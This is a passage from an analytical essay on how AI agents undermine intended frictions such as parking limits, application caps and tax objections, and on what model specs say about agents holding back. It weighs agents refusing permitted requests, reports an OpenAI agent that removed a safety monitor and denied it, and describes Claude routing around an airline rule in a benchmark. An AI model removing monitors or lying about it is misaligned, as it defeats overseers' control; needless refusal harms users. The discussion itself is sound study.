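A cap of this kind helps when a few people make many requests. It wouldn't help the office with 250 places, where 950 people each make one claim, and it doesn't limit the length of each request. It can also hurt an unusually productive laboratory, and a researcher who reaches the limit might ask a colleague to lead the seventh proposal.

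NIH also says it won't consider applications that AI has substantially developed to be an applicant's original ideas. This rule is much harder to enforce than the limit of six applications, which NIH can enforce by counting them, however they were written. To enforce the rule on AI, NIH has to either detect AI writing or rely on applicants' promises. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* says that the University of California, San Francisco, has its researchers certify that their applications comply.

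### Proving who is asking

Caps, like draws, fail if one person can pose as many people. Schmitz and colleagues recommend connecting digital identity to the most exposed services, because the software can then enforce a limit per person automatically. It can also fill in information the government already has, which makes claiming easier for people who have no agent.

But a login doesn't show whether a person or an agent is acting. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity*, a survey of how agents may change markets, that a person can log in and then start an agent. Identity checks limit how many claims each person makes, but they can't restore the deterrent effect of having to write one.

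The Australian bill shows how identity requirements can reduce privacy. It would have required everyone who asked for information to give their full name, partly to stop people whom the information commissioner had declared vexatious from returning under a pseudonym. Media organisations warned that whistleblowers would stop asking. The government amended the bill so that a journalist, lawyer or friend could request non-personal documents for someone without naming them, but a whistleblower would still have had to trust that person. The rule would also have been a weak defence against bots, since software can easily invent a name.

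An office often needs to know only whether a person has applied before, and cryptography lets it check this without learning the person's name. Suppose the government checks each resident once and puts a secret key on their phone. When the resident applies for a service, the phone combines the key with the service's name to make a code, and sends it with a proof that the key is genuine. The same person always gets the same code at the same service, so the office can detect a second application. Each service gets a different code for that person, so two services can't match their codes to build a record of someone.

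Such a system still excludes people who lack documents or a suitable phone, and somebody has to do the first check. The World Foundation does this by scanning people's irises. People can replace a stolen password but not an iris, so a mistake in storing the scans could affect them for life. Shahidi and colleagues think proof-of-personhood systems can preserve privacy but would need mass adoption to make much difference. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, according to Schmitz and colleagues, though its quality varies widely.

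### The Dutch reform and what owners did next

Dutch homeowners can object to the official valuation of their home, which determines several taxes. Firms offered to object for them at no charge. If the objection succeeded, the municipality paid the firm a fixed contribution towards costs, and that contribution could be far more than the work was worth. Since January 2024, a law has reduced these payments and sent them to the owner instead.

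The law left the owner's right to object alone and reduced the profit from using it in bulk. Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), a report by the national supervisor of these valuations, gives the number of homes under objection:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (early count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All homes under objection | 685,000 | 355,000 | 286,000 | 220,000 |
| Through no-win-no-fee firms | 305,000 | 188,000 | 154,000 | 36,000 |
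| Others | 380,000 | 167,000 | 132,000 | 184,000 |

The law doesn't explain the whole decline. In 2024, objections that didn't come through the firms fell by 213,000, nearly twice as much as those that did. Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2025* (2025) attributes part of that year's fall to slower growth in house prices. The 2026 figures are better evidence of the law's effect. Valuations rose by 10.6% on average, which would normally lead to more objections, yet the firms' objections fell by 77%. Waarderingskamer says the firms had almost stopped advertising.

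Objections from everyone else rose by 39% in the same year. According to the supervisor's covering letter, the count of owners' own objections includes some that municipalities settled informally, and higher valuations probably account for part of the rise. The letter has no figures on AI. But the reform works by making bulk objections unprofitable for firms, and an owner whose agent costs a few cents doesn't need to make a profit. If more owners use agents, the total number of objections could rise again without the firms.

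Fewer objections may also leave more errors uncorrected. The Dutch government told parliament in 2023 that about four in ten objections concerning homes were at least partly successful (Tweede Kamer, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2023). The firms filed 269,000 fewer objections in 2026 than in 2023. If their cases succeeded at the same rate, that could mean more than 100,000 fewer corrections. This is an upper estimate, because owners may have objected themselves and valuations may have improved. Waarderingskamer believes that owners remain well protected, since most municipalities are easy to reach and many correct mistakes without a formal objection.

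Municipalities are also trying to prevent the mistakes. From 2027 they must periodically check a home's details with its owner before setting its value, and must give owners a clearer valuation report. Many owners already received such a report in 2026. An owner who can see that the municipality has the right floor area has less reason to ask an agent to look for errors.

### Turning up, and taking a test

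Requiring people to attend in person stops today's software agents, but it brings back the waste of the old hassle. If an appointment is as bad as losing $150, it wastes just as much. The requirement also keeps out anyone who is too ill to travel or can't leave work. People with money could hire a stand-in unless staff check identities.

A short visit can still be worthwhile if the office uses it to check something, as with the asset test in the Indonesian villages. An office that copies this approach should keep the visit short and put its effort into the test.

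A direct test is meant to measure the trait that the inconvenience indicated only indirectly. An employer can watch an applicant do an hour of the job, and a clinic can have a nurse assess how ill each patient is. The office, rather than the applicants, then pays for the sorting. If checking a claim costs $20, checking 950 claims costs the office $19,000, about half of what the hassle used to cost applicants.

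Tests also make mistakes, and the Indonesian one turned away many very poor applicants. How well a test works as agents improve depends on where the answers come from. An agent can write a convincing essay at home, but it can't change the income on a tax record or sit a supervised exam for its user.

### Paying without a claim, and processing claims with AI

If the government already knows who qualifies, it can pay them without waiting for a claim. Nobody then has to fill in a form, so it no longer matters who has an agent.

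The difficulty with paying everyone automatically is the cost. In the earlier example, where only 60,000 of the 100,000 people entitled to a £1,000 benefit claimed it, the cost would rise from £60 million to £100 million. If the government won't spend more, it can pay each person £600. The 60,000 who used to claim then lose £400 each, and the other 40,000 gain £600 each. Schmitz and colleagues expect cuts like this wherever budgets can't cover full take-up. People can at least see a cut like this, whereas the old saving depended on some of them giving up on claiming.

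Automatic payment also needs accurate records of income and family circumstances, often from several agencies, and usually a change in the law. Large projects of this kind can take decades.

AI can help with processing much sooner. Suppose the office in the 1,000-person example could handle only 250 claims because it was short of staff. If AI let the same staff handle 950, everyone who wanted to claim could, and the claims would be worth $90,250 to claimants after they paid for their agents, more than twice the total from the best form of rationing. But AI can't create theatre seats or driving examiners, or enlarge a fixed benefits budget. Laws in many countries also restrict automated decisions, and it is still hard to measure how well agents do government work.

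### What governments have done so far

Governments had explicitly responded to 56% of the 84 possible floods that Schmitz and colleagues collected. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools, in 14 they added friction, and in 13 they redesigned part of the service. Most of these steps were small, and no government rebuilt a whole service. Brazil, for example, improved its detection of fake medical certificates, and a South Korean service began checking whether the case numbers in court documents were real.

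Added friction is the quickest of the three because it needs little preparation. An office that takes payments can raise a fee, and the Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from commenting on an energy plan. Added friction is also the least fair, because it most deters people who are poor or bad with computers. In many places the law forbids a fee for welfare applications. Some kinds of friction also stop working over time. The picture puzzles that websites use to tell people from software are no longer reliable, although Australia's official guidance still suggests that agencies consider an online form that can identify robots.

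Schmitz and colleagues expect that friction would be enough to keep most services running. They base this on earlier surges in demand and did not measure whether the new responses worked. But they worry that a government in the middle of a surge will choose friction because it has no time for anything else. They therefore advise governments to find out now which services are exposed and which responses are legal, since redesign has to start before a surge.

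### Markets designed for agents

Shahidi and colleagues make a more hopeful economic argument. Much of how markets work reflects how hard it is to find out what is on offer, negotiate and check that people keep their promises. Agents make all of this easier. The first result may be congestion, as when every applicant sends a tailored letter to every employer. But agents also make it practical to use better systems that economists designed long ago, which few markets adopted because people found them too much work.

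The simplest replacement is to charge for the burden a request puts on others, as with the proposed charge on cars that cruise the streets. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, now lets site owners charge for each page that software collects. Shahidi and colleagues expect some social media sites to charge for posts, so that a post would once again show that somebody thought the message worth paying for. At five cents a post, ten posts would cost a person 50 cents, and 20,000 would cost a campaign $1,000.

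A more ambitious possibility is to replace racing with matching. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method called deferred acceptance. For driving tests, each learner's agent might rank all the appointments its user could attend, and the system would request the first choice. Each appointment would provisionally go to whoever had the highest priority, such as the learner who passed the theory test earliest. The others would move on to their next choice, where they might displace someone with lower priority, who would then move on too. The process would stop when every learner had an appointment or had run out of choices.

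Under this method, a learner gains nothing by being quick, trying repeatedly or lying about their preferences. It would end the constant searching, though it wouldn't add any appointments. Markets seldom use the method, partly because people rarely want to rank hundreds of options. In an experiment that Shahidi and colleagues describe, people wrote a few sentences about the kinds of online task they liked. A language model used those descriptions to rank many tasks, and its rankings were more accurate than people's own rankings of fewer tasks.

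Hadfield and Koh (2025) are more cautious in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search an unlimited pool for a good match, but represent those people slightly inaccurately. When many qualities matter, a person does better by meeting just two candidates than by relying on the copy. Hadfield and Koh also leave open whether congestion could cancel the gains from easier searching. Driving test appointments differ mainly in date and place, so an agent can rank them fairly safely. Jobs differ in far more ways, so small errors in what an agent knows about its user could matter much more.

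## Should an agent preserve an intended inconvenience?

An office that loses a useful inconvenience may take years to replace it. Until then, whether its limit holds depends partly on what agents are willing to do. A developer could train an agent to leave some frictions alone, so that someone who asked it to move their car every two hours would still have to do it themselves. Mowshowitz's *Levels of Friction* offers some support for this approach. Mowshowitz thinks that if a tool would make something too easy, with severe consequences, people can fairly insist on doing without the tool until somebody has a solution.

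The argument for holding back has four premises:

1. The friction serves a legitimate purpose.
2. Widespread use of agents would defeat that purpose.
3. The agent can tell that this is so.
4. An agent should not do for one user what would be harmful if agents did it for everyone.

The first premise rules out protecting a gym's long hold times. It also rules out protecting the paperwork for a council tax appeal, because the appeal exists to correct wrong tax bands. Better candidates are a parking limit meant to keep out all-day parkers, a queue that gives each person one place, and a waiting period before an irreversible action.

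The second premise doesn't always hold. An agent that tracks deadlines can make a cooling-off period work better, but it can also make a compulsory wait nearly useless, so a developer can't settle the matter by switching off one ability.

### Guessing what a rule is for

A parking sign states the limit but not the reason. An agent can search the council's minutes in seconds, which few drivers would do, but the minutes may give several reasons or none. Purposes are also often mixed. For example, an insurer may require paperwork both to check a patient's need and to wear down the doctor.

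An agent that is usually right about which inconveniences are worth preserving can still be wrong most of the times it holds back. Suppose it meets 100 tedious steps, ten of which are worth preserving. It recognises nine of those ten and wrongly flags 18 of the other 90. If it holds back in all 27 cases, two-thirds of the affected users lose its help for no good reason.

Holding back may still be worthwhile if the stakes are high enough. If it costs each of the 27 users $20 and saves other people $100 in each of the nine good cases, it costs $540 and saves $900. If it saves other people only $50 in each good case, it saves $450 in total, and the agent does more harm than good.

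An agent should help people claim benefits even when the inconvenience of applying is intended, because the people it deters may be those who most need help. When American disability offices closed, about eight in ten of the people who gave up applying would have qualified. An agent that refused to fill in forms in order to preserve a deterrent would do similar harm. Having to apply did improve targeting in the Indonesian villages, but researchers needed years of data to find out, and an agent has no way of knowing which kind of programme it is dealing with.

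### One car and a hundred cars

An old moral test, which philosophers call universalisation, is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Taken literally, it forbids too much. If all of a bank's customers withdrew their savings on the same morning, the bank would fail, but withdrawing one's savings isn't wrong. The test is more convincing when many people are about to do the same thing.

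Suppose an area has 100 free two-hour parking spaces, 14 of which are usually empty. A hundred commuters own self-driving cars, and each would be $25 a day better off sending the car from space to space than taking the train. A space that commuters' cars fill all day could have served four visitors, and each visitor who can't park loses $10.

The first 14 cars use empty spaces and harm nobody. Each further car gains its owner $25 and costs visitors $40. With n cars, where n is at least 14, the total gain is

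25n − 40(n − 14) = 560 − 15n dollars a day.

That is a gain of $350 with 14 cars and a loss of $940 with 100. The total turns negative at the 38th car.

One commuter's car makes little difference, but a developer whose agents drive 60 of the cars turns a possible gain into a loss of $340 by allowing the practice. Anthropic similarly notes in the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants its models to behave, that copies of a model share the same weights, so they tend to make the same choices and their mistakes add up. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same is therefore close to predicting what will happen when a widely used agent adopts a practice.

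But refusing every request isn't the best policy either, because it would leave 14 spaces empty and give up the $350. It would be better for agents to park only where there is room to spare and to leave when the street fills up. If every agent followed that rule, visitors would lose nothing. The test therefore supports limiting re-parking more than banning it.

### When someone else's agent does it anyway

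Suppose the developer of those 60 agents tells them to hold back, but another company's agents are waiting for any free space. The first company's users lose $25 each, the second company's users gain $25 each, and visitors still can't park. Likewise, if one learner's agent stops checking for cancelled driving tests, another learner's agent gets the appointment.

Tax appeals are different, because no household appeals just because its neighbour didn't. If an agent declines to write a hopeless appeal, the agency has one fewer to read. Restraint by a single developer can therefore reduce a workload, but it does little to ease competition for scarce places unless that developer supplies most of the competing agents. This is a problem for the argument, because the frictions that govern queues and parking spaces are among those with the clearest purpose. They need a rule that binds every agent,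 like the driving agency's ban on automated searching.

A developer that restricts its agent when competitors don't may also lose customers. In an earlier version of its public rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI relies on a similar effect. It gives companies that build on its models wide latitude, trusting that those with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive.

People have also long hired accountants, solicitors and line-standers, and nobody expects an accountant to fill in a tax return slowly. The usual argument for treating agents differently is scale. Human help costs a wage, so it never reached enough people to overwhelm an office, while an agent can reach millions within months. That explains why agents could break a system that accountants didn't, but not why people who can't afford an accountant should be the ones to put up with the inconvenience.

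### Who gave the developer the job?

A council can set a parking limit because voters elected its members and can vote them out, but nobody elected an AI company to add unwritten limits of its own. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar warn in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) that companies could police their customers with the methods that keep models well behaved. An agent that handles most of what a person does online could block an action before it happens, whether or not the rule against it was legitimate.

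One answer is that the developer has to choose whether the agent will move cars or refuse. An agent that moves cars for most commuters changes the street in a way nobody voted for. But refusing is more presumptuous. The driver asked for the car to be moved, the law allows it, and the council can change the sign if it dislikes the result. A driver whose agent refuses has nobody to appeal to and may never learn that the car could have been moved.

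The lack of a mandate is a strong reason against secret or absolute refusals, but a much weaker one against a published default that the user can change, such as asking before holding more than two restaurant tables.

### Loyalty, law and purpose

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish "platform agents", which serve the company that controls them, from "agent advocates", which act only in their user's interests. They want agents to be more like a lawyer, who represents one side, than a matchmaker, who goes back and forth between two. Today's big platforms go back and forth while also serving themselves, and an agent that did the same would know its user as well as a close friend does. They also want regulators to stop platforms from blocking agent advocates.

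In the parking example, an agent advocate would re-park the car. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their proposal doesn't deal with collective action problems, in which each party acts sensibly and everyone ends up worse off, but they add that loyal agents don't necessarily make such problems worse. In this case, loyal agents do make the problem worse than it was before agents existed. However, Kapoor and colleagues are comparing agent advocates with platform agents, which would probably re-park the car too and also try to sell the driver something.

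They also propose clearinghouses, independent services that agents' transactions would pass through. These would mainly guard against fraud and collusion but would also monitor for harm to outsiders. A clearinghouse might detect that one user had reserved ten restaurant tables for the same evening, but it would not detect a car changing parking spaces, because that involves no transaction.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, argues instead that an agent should be loyal to its user but refuse to break the law, even when breaking it would benefit the user. It contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when the consequences of getting caught would outweigh the benefit to its user, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. The argument is strongest for agents that do government work, because officials can check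 power by refusing unlawful orders, and replacing them with obedient software would remove that check.

They do not ask agents to obey every law perfectly. They care more about central parts of criminal and constitutional law than about obscure regulations. They would also sometimes let an agent do something it thinks might be illegal, because a strict duty could make it useless wherever the law is unclear.

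For most intended frictions, this standard gives the same answer as loyalty, because using an agent is legal. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a later article that builds on the proposal, concedes that the law will always have gaps, that clever AI systems will be good at finding them, and that a law-following system may use a loophole because loopholes are legal by definition. The article suggests that an agent also needs good character in grey areas. It proposes that Congress assess the character of important government systems much as senators assess a nominee for office, but that review would not extend to an app that parks cars.

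Under the remaining standard, an agent considers a rule's purpose as well as its text. This is the only one of the three standards that would require an agent to leave room for visitors. It also has the weaknesses of an unwritten limit in court, since users can't know in advance what purpose the agent will decide a rule has. An agent's guess does less damage than a judge's, because a user who disagrees can do the task by hand or use another agent. That protection is weaker if a few developers supply nearly all the agents and train them to make the same guesses.

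### What developers' rules say

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec's five main values are now faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Care includes attention to the people affected and to relevant social and professional norms.

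Re-parking can foreseeably leave a visitor without a space, so these values give an agent some reason to hold back. But the Spec also values people's ability to choose and act for themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Social norms don't settle the question either. Most drivers would think it rude to hold a space all day on a crowded street, but people haven't yet settled on a norm for a car that does this on its own.

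In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that controlling side effects used to be a "root" rule, which nobody could override, but is now a user-level rule, which a user can explicitly set aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change but consulted Claude Opus, which thought it made no practical difference. Obeying the law is still a root rule. A driver who knows about the crowded street and insists could therefore probably have the car moved, but not parked illegally.

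The Spec also tells the model to follow the spirit of its instructions as well as the letter, and not to get round restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. This passage is about instructions given to the model by OpenAI or by an app's developer or user, so it doesn't cover loopholes in other rules, such as those on a parking sign.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one such example, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should check with its user if a supplier's bank details have changed, and hardly anyone would disagree with that. It would be more instructive to say whether an agent should tell its user that a booking it is about to make will probably go unused.

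Anthropic's constitution relies more on character and judgment than on rules. The January 2026 version recommends asking what policy one would want a broad class of agents to follow in the same situation, which is close to the universalisation premise. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response to all of them. That exercise mainly guards against the few senders who mean harm, whereas in the parking example all 100 drivers mean well and the harm comes from their combined effect. The constitution doesn't discuss rules that depend on inconvenience, so Claude has to work out for itself whether these ideas apply to such rules.

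Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models is stricter in tone. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This would stop the car from re-parking if it covers any rule the model encounters and if "work around" includes following a rule's text while defeating its purpose. If it covers only the limits that people have placed on the model, it doesn't apply to parking rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

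*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) says that developers have little independent guidance on how to write model specs, and lists eight open problems.

A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Constantin notes that one of the company's agents had recently removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on OpenAI's own compliance tests, but those tests covered only text conversations, not the agents that would do the re-parking.

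### A ticket that nobody could change

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described the model's performance on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In one task, the model plays an airline's service agent, and a distressed customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow changes to such bookings, so the benchmark expects the model to refuse.

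Claude noticed that the policy did let customers upgrade to a different cabin and change tickets in that cabin. It offered to upgrade the booking and then change the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic called the solution legitimate and insightful, but added that in other settings, cleverly avoiding an intended constraint could count as gaming the rules.

Whether Claude did well depends on why the airline bans changes. Suppose a basic ticket costs $150 and a flexible one $230, and 100 travellers think they might have to change their plans. If they all buy flexible tickets, the airline earns an extra $8,000. If they know about the upgrade route, they can all buy basic tickets, and only the ten whose plans change pay the extra $80, so the airline earns an extra $800. If the airline wanted to sell flexibility in advance, it has lost $7,200. If it only wanted to avoid the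 work of changing cheap tickets, it has been paid for that work and has kept ten customers happy.

The answer also depends on whom the agent works for. In this test Claude represented the airline, so the policy was its employer's instruction, and a good employee who found such a gap would ask a manager before telling every caller about it. If Claude had been the passenger's agent, suggesting a paid upgrade would have been ordinary good service. All three standards would permit it, unless the agent was so sure of the airline's purpose that it put the airline's income ahead of the passenger's trip.

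The test therefore shows that a model could find a permitted route a year ago, and would use it to help a sympathetic customer. It doesn't show whether the model considered the rule's purpose, because the benchmark gave it little information about that purpose. The loophole experiment by Liu and colleagues is newer, but it trained models to score highly, so it measured how well they find gaps and not whether they hold back when exploiting one would do harm.

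A better test would keep a rule's wording the same and change only the reason for it. In one version, a two-hour limit keeps spaces free for patients at a clinic. In another, the council has forgotten why it put up the sign. An agent that treats both versions alike is ignoring the rule's purpose, whatever its developer's rules require. The test should also vary how many other agents are making the same request, since one re-parked car may be harmless even if many would not be. No such test appears to have been published.

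### Five requests

The three standards can be compared on requests that agents already receive or soon will:

| Request | Loyalty to the user | Obedience to the law | Regard for purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-park the car every two hours | Do it | Do it if the sign allows | Only where there is room to spare |
| Appeal the tax band | Do it | Do it truthfully | Do it if the case is plausible |
| Cancel the subscription | Do it | Do it | Do it |
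| Hold ten restaurant tables | Do it | Usually do it | Hold one or two |
| Skip the pause before a large purchase | Depends on which of the user's wishes count | Do it unless the law requires the pause | Keep the pause, or ask again later |

The subscription is an easy case because nobody outside the gym benefits from the hassle. The tax appeal is nearly as easy, but an agent can still spare the agency some pointless work by checking the evidence first and giving the user honest advice. It doesn't need to consider unwritten limits to do this. In the earlier example of 1,000 households, if agents advised against appealing when the chance of winning was below 10%, and their users agreed, there would be 100 fewer appeals and only five fewer successful ones.

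A limit can be better than either full service or refusal. Suppose 40 people each want a restaurant table on Friday in a town with 100 tables. If every person's agent tries to hold ten, the ten fastest agents take all 100, so 30 people find nothing and 90 tables come free at the last minute. If every agent holds two, all 40 people get a choice of tables and 20 remain for anyone else. The limit takes little away from diners, since few need ten options for one dinner.

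The large purchase is different because the pause mostly protects the person who wants to skip it. Loyalty to the user doesn't clearly settle what the agent should do, since someone who wants a €2,000 sofa tonight may wish a few days later that the agent had waited. The new Model Spec discusses a similar case, an angry email that its writer may regret. In that case, the model can mention the possible regret, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. On that approach, the agent would suggest waiting until morning, then buy the sofa if the user still wanted it.

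The question is harder when the user has asked for the inconvenience in advance. In a calm moment, somebody might tell an agent to make them wait two days before any purchase over €500, even if they later beg it not to. *Levels of Friction* recommends such commitments to people who would otherwise choose badly. But under the 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same person, so the user could cancel the rule as soon as they were excited about buying something. Mowshowitz says the new version leaves this order of authority fundamentally unchanged. A developer that wanted to support such commitments would have to offer them as a setting that takes two days to switch off.

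When a waiting period protects other people, as with handgun purchases, the user's permission isn't enough to justify removing it. An agent should not get around such a wait, even if it finds a legal way to do so.

### Between doing it and refusing

An agent can tell its user about the effect on others and then do as it is told. The driver may not know that the street is nearly full or that the limit keeps spaces free for a clinic. Telling them respects their freedom to decide and gives them a chance to be considerate. Many will carry on anyway, because they get the whole benefit of the space while the harm falls on the patients. An agent that repeated the warning every two hours would also annoy its user, who would soon switch it off.

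Asking first is more useful when the user's own interests are at stake, or when the agent is unsure what the user wants. Before reserving a second table, the agent might ask whether the user would really consider both restaurants. As with purchases, it should save such questions for large or unusual steps.

Limiting volume helps other people the most while restricting the user least. A limit of two restaurant bookings an evening, one check for cancellations an hour or one appeal per decision would hardly affect someone with an ordinary need. Setting such limits doesn't require working out each rule's purpose, only knowing that places are scarce and that somebody has to read what the agent sends. A published default is enough in most cases. A user with a good reason to hold four tables, such as a family that can't agree on a restaurant, could raise the limit, and a reseller who raised it to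 400 would be easy to spot.

Finally, an agent can identify itself as an agent. An institution such as the council or the restaurant can then decide whether to accept agents, and the developer doesn't have to guess, which largely answers the objection about mandates. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that would show what an agent can do and link it to a person or company that can be held responsible, probably without revealing the user's name. A booking office could use them to limit each user to one place, however many agents the user ran.

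The drawback of identification is that a company can use the same credentials to turn agents away, as in the Amazon dispute. Identification therefore suits public queues better than a gym's cancellation page, unless the law gives people a right to cancel through an agent. If a city knew how many of the cars parked on a street with a two-hour limit had driven themselves there, it could work out whether it had a problem and what to charge for the space.
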